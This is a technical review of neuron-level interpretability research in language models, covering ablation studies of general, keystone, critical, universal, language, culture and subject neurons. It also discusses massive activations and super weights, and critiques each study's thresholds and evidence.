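Later work tests what a label refers to by changing the text. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* shuffles the words in sentences and finds that the language-related units before and after overlap heavily, so most of them don't depend on word order. The paper also rewrites text in the Latin alphabet and concludes that the units reflect a language's script more than its structure. A neuron found with ordinary Hindi text might therefore be better described as a neuron for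 the Devanagari script.

### When there is no natural gap

A cut-off is easier to choose when the neurons fall into clearly separated groups. If most neurons had a largest share near 0.25 and a separate group had largest shares near 0.90, any cut-off between 0.40 and 0.80 would select nearly the same neurons.

If selectivity varies smoothly, the number of neurons labelled "domain-specific" depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose the number of neurons above the cut-off halves with each increase of 0.05. Lowering the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.50 then quadruples the number of "domain-specific" neurons. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, the distribution for academic subjects has a single peak and falls quickly, with no second group that a cut-off could separate.

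The effects of ablation don't necessarily provide a boundary either. Removing the top 0.5% of neurons for Chinese from Mistral 7B raised the error on Chinese by 6.09 nats, compared with 8.58 for the top 2% and 9.03 for the top 5%. The highest-ranked neurons clearly matter most, but the additional damage shrinks gradually. A researcher could reasonably stop at any of these points, depending on whether it is worse to miss a useful neuron or to include an unnecessary one.

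"General" is especially easy to misuse as a label for every neuron that isn't classed as specific. In Zhou and colleagues' six models, only 10% to 24% of neurons scored at least twice as high on one group of texts as on any other. The rest include neurons that score similarly on every group, but also neurons shared by two groups and neurons that contribute very little to any. A neuron should count as general only if its activity reaches a set minimum in every domain.

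### Making a classification credible

Repeating the analysis with several cut-offs shows which conclusions depend on the choice of cut-off. Zhou and colleagues selected 1%, 3.125%, 6.25% and 12.5% of neurons in each of six models. Overlap was higher within a group of texts than between groups in all 24 cases, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which of the four percentages is used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* also repeats its comparison of 46 tasks with cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%.

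Researchers comparing selection rules should also keep the sets of neurons the same size, because a rule could otherwise look better just by choosing fewer neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* matches the sizes at every cut-off it tests. The effects of its chosen neurons became less specific to their languages as the sets grew, but remained more specific than those of LAPE's neurons throughout.

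Resampling tests whether individual labels are stable. The researcher labels neurons using one random part of the documents, repeats this with another part, and records how many neurons keep their labels. Zhou and colleagues found that, of the neurons with a clear preference in the first half of their documents, 75% to 85% scored highest on the same group of texts in the second half, compared with about 11% expected by chance if nine labels were equally common. The other 15% to 25% changed labels despite their clear initial preference, and neurons close to a cut-off are likely to be less stable. Reporting how often each neuron receives a label would show this uncertainty.

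The sample also has to be long enough, because a short prompt can produce an unstable list of neurons even when its topic is clear. In CoreInfer's experiments, the set of core neurons was still changing when a text was shorter than 100 tokens, but changed little between 200 and 300. Adding 64 tokens to a text of 256 changed only 6% of the set.

Testing neurons on new documents from the same source is a weaker test than using text from a new source. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects neurons using Wikipedia text, then changes them and measures the effects on other Wikipedia text and on FLORES+, a separate collection of translated sentences. For neurons specific to one language, the damage to that language per neuron was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE's neurons on Wikipedia and 5.4 times as large on FLORES+, so the advantage over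 LAPE doesn't depend on encyclopedia prose.

Zhou and colleagues' two halves contain different documents from the same datasets. Their mathematics texts include GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Selecting neurons on one and checking them on the other would be a harder test of whether the neurons respond to mathematics in general or to one style of problem.

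## General neurons

A neuron that is active in every domain and task might handle something common to all text, such as grammar. It might instead do something unrelated to the text's content, such as keeping residual stream values at a scale that later layers can process. Removing either kind could damage every ability, so ablation alone doesn't distinguish them.

Estimates of the number of general neurons vary widely. SelectInfer's general core contains about 60% of the most active neurons, while other studies report at most a few dozen general neurons in a whole model.

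### Neurons shared across languages

Wang and colleagues labelled neurons by the number of languages in which a given input activated them. They then set each group to zero in BLOOMZ-7B and tested the model on XNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Neurons set to zero | Share of all neurons | English accuracy | German accuracy |
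|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 53.8% | 41.8% |
| all-shared | 9.85% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| partial-shared | 10.30% | 52.9% | 40.4% |
| specific | 3.12% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| non-activated | 76.73% | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| random | 15% | 53.1% | 41.8% |

The all-shared neurons clearly matter most, and not only for language understanding. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so a model that scores 3.5% has mostly stopped giving valid answers.

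The result also doesn't identify a fixed set of general neurons, because almost no neuron kept its label from one input to the next. The four groups' shares add up to 100%, which suggests the researchers chose the neurons separately for each question. If so, removing the all-shared group removes much of the model's activity on that question, whichever neurons produce it.

On a second task, the model read an altered fact in English and answered a question about it in one of several languages. Removing the all-shared neurons lowered English accuracy from 96.2% to 11.0%. The random control was much weaker evidence for the importance of these neurons than on the first task, because removing a random 5% of neurons lowered Russian accuracy from 30.6% to 0.8%. Removing a similar number of specific neurons left it at 30.4%. The random set presumably included some all-shared neurons, while the specific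 set by definition had none.

### Keystone neurons

In an ICML 2026 paper, Ji and colleagues looked for a much smaller group of neurons that stays the same across inputs. They call these keystone neurons. One of their sets of four prompts asked about file sharing in an operating system, the distance between two points, a Python function for finding non-prime numbers, and, in Chinese, how many chocolates two sisters had left. They ranked neurons by their activations on each prompt, as described earlier, and switched off more and more of the top candidates until the model failed.

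They measured failure on MMLU (general knowledge), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and EvalPlus (programming). They also measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | C4 perplexity |
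|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% | 11.8 |
| | 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| | 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 82.1% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 66.9% | 15.7 |
| | 126 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.5 |
| | 126 random | 82.4% | 63.8% | 85.6% | 65.1% | 17.2 |

The 90 neurons in the Llama model are 0.0072% of the paper's total, which counts attention channels too.

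Removing random neurons as a control did little damage in Llama, and Ji and colleagues had to remove about 144,000 of them, or 10%, before all four scores reached zero. Removing neurons with unusually large weights did more damage but didn't cause a complete collapse. In Qwen3-8B, however, removing even 126 random neurons lowered the model's MATH500 score by 30 points.

Different prompts identify largely the same neurons, with overlaps ranging from 73.8% in Mixtral-8x7B to 97.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the number of keystone neurons varies widely, even between closely related models. Mixtral-8x7B has 151 and its instruction-tuned version has 6,400. The procedure counts every neuron ranked above the point of failure, including any that contribute nothing to the failure.

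Ji and colleagues also tested whether these neurons merely supply a constant. They fixed each neuron at either its average over an earlier response or its value on that response's first generated token. Accuracy was zero in both cases, so they conclude that the model needs the exact values these neurons take on each token. This is surprising because they also found that keystone activations vary little relative to their size, so an average should be a good substitute. Small variations in a large activation may matter a lot, or the replacement may have affected tokens on which these neurons behave differently, such as the first token of the prompt.

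Ji and colleagues trained only the weights of keystone neurons on 10,000 mathematics examples. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 51.2%, whereas training all the weights lowered it to 31.4%. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct improved from 29.3% to 50.3% on GSM8K's school word problems, compared with 45.0% after full training. On a test of recognising unsafe content, the larger model improved from 71.5% to 82.8%, compared with 75.7% after full training.

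The gain on MATH500 is eight problems out of 500, and full training is a weak comparison for the larger model because it made the model worse. The experiment also doesn't test training an equal number of random neurons, so it shows that training very few weights can work well, but not that they have to be keystone weights.

### Critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, reported even smaller sets. Their paper, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, covers 21 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They add random noise to the vectors representing a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and measure how much each neuron's activation changes:

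$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|a_i(x) - a_i(x + \alpha\epsilon_k)\right|$$

Here *x* is the original input, each $\epsilon_k$ is a noise sample, α = 5 sets the noise strength, and *K* = 100 is the number of samples. They switch off the highest-ranked neurons one at a time, without restoring the earlier ones, until perplexity is at least ten times its original value.

Disabling between 3 and 45 critical neurons was enough to make the tested models fail. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, disabling three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to 22,400. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, after their critical neurons were disabled. Different input texts and languages led to the same critical neurons, provided the text was longer than ten tokens.

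Perplexity rose from 10 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B and about 2,200-fold in the 72B model. The paper's abstract describes the 72B model collapsing, with perplexity rising by up to 20 orders of magnitude, but that figure comes from Gemma-7B.

The critical neurons were mostly in the first and last layers, in the down-projection matrix, which contains the feed-forward neurons' output vectors. But they may not be feed-forward neurons in the usual sense, because the reported percentages imply that Llama-3-8B has about 226 million neurons, nearly 500 times its number of feed-forward neurons. If the paper counts each output of the down-projection as a neuron, a critical neuron there is one of the numbers a layer adds to the residual stream, and many feed-forward neurons contribute to it.

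In the most informative experiment, Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to at most 18.5 when they removed any one neuron, at most 24.9 when they removed any three, and 1.6 million when they removed all four. Redundancy explains these results better than their description of the neurons as a highly interdependent unit, since any one of the four is enough to keep the model working. If each neuron needed the others, removing one would already have caused serious damage.

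Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons aren't just outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but the neurons could still matter because their activations are huge. The importance score measures absolute change, so it favours large activations.

Ji and colleagues found 42 keystone neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while Qin and colleagues found four. The studies differ in how they count neurons and define failure, so neither number is a reliable count of the model's general neurons.

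### What the collapse measures

The model kept some of its abilities despite scoring zero on every test. Removing the keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B raised its perplexity only from 15.7 to 19.5, which means it still gave the correct next token, on average, about four-fifths of its original probability. It could predict ordinary text reasonably well, even though it scored zero on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

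One possible explanation is that the model could no longer write a usable answer. Small errors can accumulate over a long response, and a response that repeats itself or never gives a final letter is marked wrong even if the model still encodes the relevant knowledge. Researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers instead of having it generate a response.

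In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, removing keystone neurons raised C4 perplexity from 69 to 521, and removing random neurons raised it almost as much, to 501. But MMLU accuracy was zero without the keystone neurons and 45.8% without the random ones. Perplexity and accuracy measure different kinds of damage, so neither alone is enough to show that general knowledge has disappeared.

The extreme perplexities in Qin and colleagues' study also look more like the result of a disrupted signal than of lost knowledge. A model with no knowledge, giving every token the same probability, would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 256,000 for Gemma-7B. A perplexity of 6 × 10²¹ means the model gave very high probability to wrong tokens.

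### Massive activations and super weights

Massive activations are values in the residual stream that are often several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They occur in a few dimensions and only on a few tokens, typically the first token of a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through the Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early layers add them, the middle layers leave them almost unchanged, and late layers cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of the second layer creates them.

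Gated neurons are well suited to producing such values. Sun and colleagues found that the neurons responsible have gate weights and input weights that point in almost the same direction. Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged, so if the two sets of weights are identical, the activation is approximately a square:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot w_i)\,(x \cdot w_i) \approx (x \cdot w_i)^2$$

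Raising the weighted sum from 3 to 30 raises the activation from about 9 to 900. The neuron's output vector also has unusually large entries in the affected positions, which further increases the result. Researchers disagree about the trigger. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to a single number in the layer's input and argues that an earlier explanation applies to only a few models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) agrees that the values appear abruptly in one layer, and adds that their direction then stays stable.

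These values matter because each layer rescales its input before using it. Suppose a stream has 4,096 numbers, four of them equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. The usual rescaling divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by 64, which shrinks the ordinary numbers to 0.03. If three of the large values disappear, the ordinary numbers become 0.06. If all four disappear, they become 1, about 31 times their rescaled size with all four present, and later layers would receive a very different input for that token.

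This could explain why removing three of Llama-3.2-1B's critical neurons does little and removing the fourth is catastrophic. The damage would also spread beyond the first token, because many attention heads place most of their attention on it regardless of the text. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations make this possible by giving the token a nearly constant representation. A token that attracts attention this way is called an attention sink.

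Sun and colleagues also found that a different arrangement of the rescaling steps can suppress massive activations without harming language modelling. So a model can learn language without them, although one that has already learned with them may fail if they are suddenly removed.

Neurons that create massive activations are hard to classify. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that a fixed set of neurons in the second layer of Llama-3.2-3B has large positive gate sums on sink tokens and negative ones on other tokens. Such a neuron could be active on just one token in every text, so it would be general if researchers counted texts but almost inactive if they counted tokens.

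A super weight is a single weight whose removal has a similarly drastic effect. Most are in the down-projection, so a super weight is usually one number in one feed-forward neuron's output vector. Yu and colleagues introduced the term when they traced activation spikes to these weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models, removing the largest weights instead had no measurable effect, which shows that a weight's size alone doesn't make it crucial.

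Their results for OLMo-7B are the best evidence that knowledge can survive a collapse. Removing its super weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on elementary science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where guessing gives about 25%. The test counted whichever of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability as its choice, so the model didn't have to generate any text. In the smaller OLMo-1B, however, accuracy fell to 27.0%, so the knowledge doesn't always remain usable.

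Subramanian and colleagues also tried training only the largest weights. Accuracy fell to about 25% in both OLMo models when they trained between 100 and 8,192 of them. This seems to contradict Ji and colleagues' success with keystone neurons, but Ji and colleagues trained whole rows and columns and used a learning rate five times lower. Training 4,096 random weights from the same matrices raised OLMo-1B from 60.7% to 64.2%, which confirms that a few weights aren't special just because training them improves accuracy.

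Maintaining the signal therefore explains the critical neurons well, but the keystone neurons less completely. Ji and colleagues selected keystone neurons by their activations on generated tokens, not on the first token of the prompt, and Qwen3-8B's small rise in perplexity doesn't resemble a general breakdown of the signal. A more direct test would remove the keystone neurons, restore only the massive activations, and see which abilities return.

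### Neurons that recur across models

If general neurons do a job that every language model needs, they might be expected to appear in separately trained models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Medium that started training from different random weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons from different copies. For neuron *i*, the score is:

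$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

The first term is the neuron's correlation with its best match in model *m*. The second is the best correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of *m*. The score is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models in *M*. A high score means the same individual neuron reappears in other models, not just the same information spread over a layer.

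Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Many of these neurons had clear meanings, such as a particular letter or medical text. Most of these "universal" neurons were rarely active, so the term does not mean that a neuron is general.

The most frequently active neurons were mostly in the first quarter of the network. They had no close match in separately trained copies of the model, which suggests that such copies can handle general functions with different individual neurons. Almost all of these neurons had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, so they partly cancel the patterns they detect. This could be a way of controlling the signal, but Gurnee and colleagues list it among the results they don't fully understand.

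The study also found neurons whose function doesn't depend on a particular subject. An "entropy neuron" in the last layer has a large output vector that hardly favours any token over another. It lengthens the residual stream vector, so the final rescaling shrinks the other components more. This makes the model less confident but mostly preserves the order of its predictions. Other neurons direct an attention head towards the first token, which effectively switches the head off because that token usually contributes little to its output.

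Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of GPT-2 Small at three stages of training. The share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next stage. Removing universal neurons, especially those in the first layer, substantially changed the model's predictions.

Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons made little difference. This is hard to accept at face value, since those neurons make up about 94% of all feed-forward neurons. The finding that universal neurons persist is more convincing.

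### Excluding the most active neurons

Armstrong and colleagues discard the most active 0.1% of neurons before looking for specialists, because even a few general neurons can make a "Spanish" set look more important for Spanish than it is. Removing a random set of neurons for comparison doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose the Spanish set contains 1% of a model's neurons, including all four neurons of a critical set. A random set of the same size has only about one chance in 100 million of containing the same four, so removing it looks harmless.

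Redundancy makes such comparisons even more misleading. If the Spanish list contains all four redundant general neurons and the French list contains only three, removing the French list may have almost no effect because the fourth neuron remains. The researcher could conclude that Spanish depends on dedicated neurons and French doesn't, when the real difference is one general neuron.

Excluding the most active neurons can remove domain specialists. Of the four example neurons used earlier to compare scoring rules, the code specialist D has the highest average over all domains (0.65, against 0.5 for the general neuron A), so an exclusion rule would remove D first. The rule can also miss the neurons it is meant to exclude. A neuron with an activation of 1,000 on the first token of a 2,000-token text and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.5, the same as A.

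## Domain-specific neurons

Studies have reported domain-specific neurons for languages, national cultures and kinds of image. Most of these studies choose in advance what percentage of neurons to count as domain-specific, so the number they find is less useful as evidence than how much the model's performance drops without those neurons, and in which domains.

### Kinds of image

Huo and colleagues made an early search for domain-specific neurons outside language in 2024. They studied LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, two models that pass the output of an image encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used questions about images from five domains: everyday scenes, medical images, scanned documents, driving scenes, and aerial photographs. With LAPE's entropy formula, they selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in each part of the model, then used an activation threshold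 to assign these neurons to domains. Their finding that less than 1% of neurons are domain-specific therefore follows from the 1% cutoff.

Switching off a domain's neurons had small and inconsistent effects. In LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy on aerial photographs fell from 42.5% to 38.5%, the largest drop in the study, but the score for driving rose from 20.6 to 24.2. Switching off the medical neurons in InstructBLIP's language model raised its accuracy on medical images from 28.1% to 32.6%.

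Huo and colleagues found that removing the neurons changed the models' final internal states much more than their answers. They argue that the models therefore contain domain-specific information but fail to use it. For aerial photographs in LLaVA-NeXT, removing the neurons changed the states by 50% of their original length. But removing the same number of random neurons changed them by 33%, and removing only the selected neurons in the language model changed them by 0.02%. A simpler explanation is that the entropy rule selected neurons that contribute little to answering these questions.

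### Languages

The evidence for language neurons is stronger. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1-8B. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy included 1,492 for Tibetan, 681 for Chinese, 298 for Spanish and only 61 for English. Languages with non-Latin scripts tended to have more neurons than languages written in the Latin alphabet, and the two groups shared few. Swedish and Danish had 290 neurons in common, more than two-thirds of each set, so most of the neurons identified for Danish are not specific to it.

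The researchers then asked the model six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in one language and tried to force an answer in another. They set the first language's neurons to zero and added to each of the second language's neurons its average activation for that language. Using the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, they got an answer in the intended language 55% of the time, compared with 43% when they replaced the activations with the averages. The comparison has no control with random neurons, but boosting random neurons would be unlikely to switch an answer to a particular language, such as Korean.

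Removing language neurons was less effective. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the neurons for English, then French and other widely used languages, to see which language the model would use next when answering English questions. Zeroing the neurons wasn't enough, so they set the activations to −1 in Llama 3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. The Llama model then gave some answers in Spanish, French and Russian and, as the neurons for more languages were switched off, in Arabic, Chinese and Thai. If the researchers changed the gate's output, the neurons could never reach these values on their own, because Swish doesn't go that low. The experiment shows that an extreme change to these neurons can make the model answer in other languages, but it doesn't show that the model depends on them to answer in English.

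Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, propose a function for some language neurons. They argue that the early layers of a multilingual model move each sentence's internal state from a region particular to its language to a shared region close to English, and that the last layers move it back. They score each neuron by how much closer it brings the state to its destination:

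$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos\big(h_k + a_{i,k}\,w^{\text{out}}_i,\; C\big) - \cos\big(h_k,\; C\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward part for sentence *k*, $C$ is the average state in the destination region, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For each language, the researchers selected the 1,000 neurons (0.2% of the model's total) that did most to move states into the shared region, and another 1,000 that did most to move them out.

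Removing the inward-moving neurons from Llama 3-8B lowered its F1 score on questions it had originally answered well. The score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, fell by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Removing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 0.01 to 0.04.

However, most of these neurons are not language-specific. Except for the Japanese set, their activations had little correlation with the language of the text, and the Italian and Dutch sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.75. The pattern of damage is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, since Italian and Dutch start closest to English and should need the least moving. The Italian and Dutch sets may contain more general neurons, which a test on English questions could reveal. The outward-moving neurons are better candidates for language neurons. They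 were mostly in the last layer, and those that moved the state furthest had the strongest correlation with the language.

### Cultures

A neuron that is active on Chinese text might respond to the language or to the culture the text describes. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by applying the entropy rule twice, first to Wikipedia in six languages and then to proverbs, literature, social norms and survey statements from six associated cultures. Each time they selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then removed the language neurons from the culture set. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and most culture neurons were in the upper layers.

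This subtraction removes only neurons that passed the language cut-off. A neuron for the German language that narrowly missed the cut-off would stay in the set and count as a neuron for German culture. The second collection also differs from Wikipedia in genre, so some of the remaining neurons may respond to features of proverbs or survey statements.

A cleaner approach keeps the language fixed. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, used English multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. They then subtracted the neuron's score on the same answer choices without the question, to exclude neurons that handle the multiple-choice format. They also excluded the neurons that scored highest on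 reading-comprehension questions whose answers were country names, so a neuron that merely passes on the word "Japan" should not count as a culture neuron.

From the remaining candidates they kept what they call *culture-general* neurons, which contribute to answering cultural questions about any country. These make up less than 1% of all neurons, but the share could hardly have been larger, because the selection started from the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and 0.2% of attention neurons. Despite the name, these neurons are domain-specific, with culture as the domain.

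The researchers used questions about food, work and sport to identify the neurons, then tested them on questions about education, family and holidays and on separate cultural benchmarks. In six models with between 8 and 27 billion parameters, switching the neurons off lowered performance on cultural tests by up to 30% and had little effect on general language understanding. Because the test topics differed from those used for selection, this is good evidence that the neurons do more than store facts about food.

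*Culture-specific* neurons had to pass a further test. The researchers kept a neuron for a country only if its score for that country was at least half a standard deviation above its average across the 16 countries. This requirement is loose, since about five of the 16 countries would pass if a neuron's scores followed a bell curve. It is therefore unsurprising that removing one country's neurons also damaged knowledge of related cultures.

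Yamamoto and colleagues found the culture-general neurons mostly in the early and middle layers, whereas Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mostly in the upper layers. Their methods could explain the difference. Namazifard and Galke compared activity on text in several languages, which would favour the late layers, where language neurons are common. Yamamoto and colleagues measured influence on answers to English questions.

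### Languages compared with academic subjects

Subjects such as medicine are harder to separate, because medical and legal questions can share a language and most of their words. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the most active 1% of neurons lowered performance on medical tasks by 20%, and removing 5% lowered it by 62.6%. But the neurons were chosen by average activation alone, without comparing medicine with another domain, so the loss of general neurons could have caused most of the drop. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses attribution instead, and finds relatively high overlap between the neurons for three legal benchmarks.

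Armstrong and colleagues used the same procedure to select neurons for subjects and languages in three models. The subjects were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The table shows the share of neurons that passed the 60% threshold in each case. It also shows the average increase in prediction error from removing the top 2% of neurons for English, code, Spanish or Chinese, compared with removing random neurons.

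| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 250,880 | 229,376 | 458,752 |
| Selective for a subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective for a language or code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Added error on the target domain (nats) | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Added error on the other domains (nats) | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |

An increase of 3.37 nats means that the correct next token gets, on average, about one twenty-ninth of the probability it would get if random neurons were removed instead. The paper's highest ratio of target-domain to other-domain damage, 595 to 1, isn't very informative, because the other-domain damage is so close to zero that a tiny change in it would alter the ratio greatly.

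The same text may have been used both to select the neurons and to test them, since the paper describes a single pool of about 49,000 tokens for each language domain and no separate test set. Luck in the selection could inflate the results slightly, but it is unlikely to explain effects of this size. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a similar contrast, in which removing neurons for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

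In every language domain, the damage levelled off by the time Armstrong and colleagues had removed 5% of neurons. In each model, the curves for Spanish and Chinese were the steepest and the curve for English was the shallowest. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a sign that English ability is spread throughout the network.

According to the paper's introduction, the top 2% of neurons account for about 94% of the maximum damage, but the results section gives an average of 72%. The lower figure fits the other results better. For Chinese in Mistral 7B, one of the steepest curves, removing 2% of neurons did 91.6% as much damage as removing 20%. The average over all domains is unlikely to be higher, since the curve for English is much shallower.

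Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that language neurons become more important as models grow, because the error added by removing them rises from the smallest model to the largest. For example, removing the top 0.5% of neurons for Chinese raised the error by 0.57 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 6.09 nats in Mistral 7B. But the three models come from different companies and differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

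The selective neurons are scattered within each layer. Armstrong and colleagues hoped to compress a model by storing only the less selective neurons at lower precision, but the usual method compresses blocks of 128 neighbours together, and they found at least one selective neuron in every block. The order of neurons within a layer has no effect on the output, so there was little reason to expect the selective ones to be grouped, and developers could rearrange the neurons before compressing the model, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest.

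### Weak preferences for academic subjects

Although no neuron passed the 60% threshold for a subject, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states) could identify a question's subject area with over 85% accuracy. The probe can succeed without selective neurons because it combines weak signals from many neurons. If a neuron's activations follow bell curves whose averages for two subjects differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, that neuron alone could identify the subject only 52% of the time. A thousand independent neurons with equally weak signals could together identify it about 94% of the time.

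Averaging over every token can also miss a neuron that responds mainly to one subject. Suppose a neuron has a magnitude of 10 on cell-biology terms, which make up 1% of the tokens in biomedical questions, and a background magnitude of 0.2 on everything else. Its mean is 0.298 for biomedicine and 0.2 for each of the other three subjects. Biomedicine's share is 0.298 / 0.898, or 0.33, so the neuron doesn't count as selective. The measure is more likely to find neurons for languages than for subjects, even if a model has both, because Spanish text differs from English on nearly every token, while biology questions differ from history questions on only some.

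Attribution may find what this average misses, since Chen and colleagues used it to select neurons that mainly affected one school subject.

Armstrong and colleagues' own ablations also suggest some specialisation by subject. Removing the top 2% of neurons for a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. On the other subjects, the extra loss was 3 to 8 points. The paper calls the subject results flat and describes the subject damage curves as no different from random, which is hard to reconcile with an extra loss of 12 to 18 points.

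The researchers attribute the damage to a loss of general question-answering ability, and point out that the neurons for elementary science harmed every subject. But a set that harms all four subjects equally adds the same amount to the average damage within subjects as to the average between them, so it can't explain why one average is up to 2.4 times the other. At least one of the sets must retain some subject preference, though it is far weaker than the preference for languages. It is hard to say how much weaker because Armstrong and colleagues measured subjects by multiple-choice accuracy and languages by prediction error.

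### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the language and code sets on 150 word problems from GSM8K, which is in English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
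| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones. With 150 problems, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so the code results are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the smaller differences could be.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons and not on the English ones. Reliance on the code neurons is plausible, but removing the English neurons also lowered the Llama model's score by 13 points. The experiment also doesn't show that the code neurons do any reasoning. Python exercises and worked solutions both contain digits, operators and short structured steps, and neurons that handle these could produce the same result. A test with numbers written as words would help distinguish these explanations.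 Either way, "code neuron" is too narrow a label, because removing these neurons hardly affects ordinary English text but makes the model much worse at English word problems.

### Separate tokens as an explanation

Armstrong and colleagues use the tokens seen in training to explain why languages have separate neurons while subjects mostly share them. Chinese and English text use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts some neurons while changing those used for English very little. Over billions of tokens, this produces a separate group of neurons for each language. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so training on them adjusts mostly the same neurons.

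This account has some support because Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where the model determines its next token. English and code neurons were spread more evenly. Gurgurov and colleagues also found language neurons mainly in late layers, and Tezuka and Inoue's outward-moving neurons were mostly in the last layer. Many language neurons may therefore help produce their language's tokens. Such neurons would be less useful for academic subjects in English, which share an output vocabulary.

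If so, the damage to next-token prediction may overstate how much of the language a model has lost. A model that can no longer produce Chinese characters would have a very high prediction error on Chinese text, even if it still understood the text. Asking it questions about Chinese passages and having it answer in English would test this.

The result for Spanish fits less well, because its damage curve was about as steep as the one for Chinese even though Spanish shares an alphabet and many word fragments with English. Armstrong and colleagues expect languages that overlap with English to have weaker or less distinct groups of neurons. Testing many languages would show whether Spanish is an exception.

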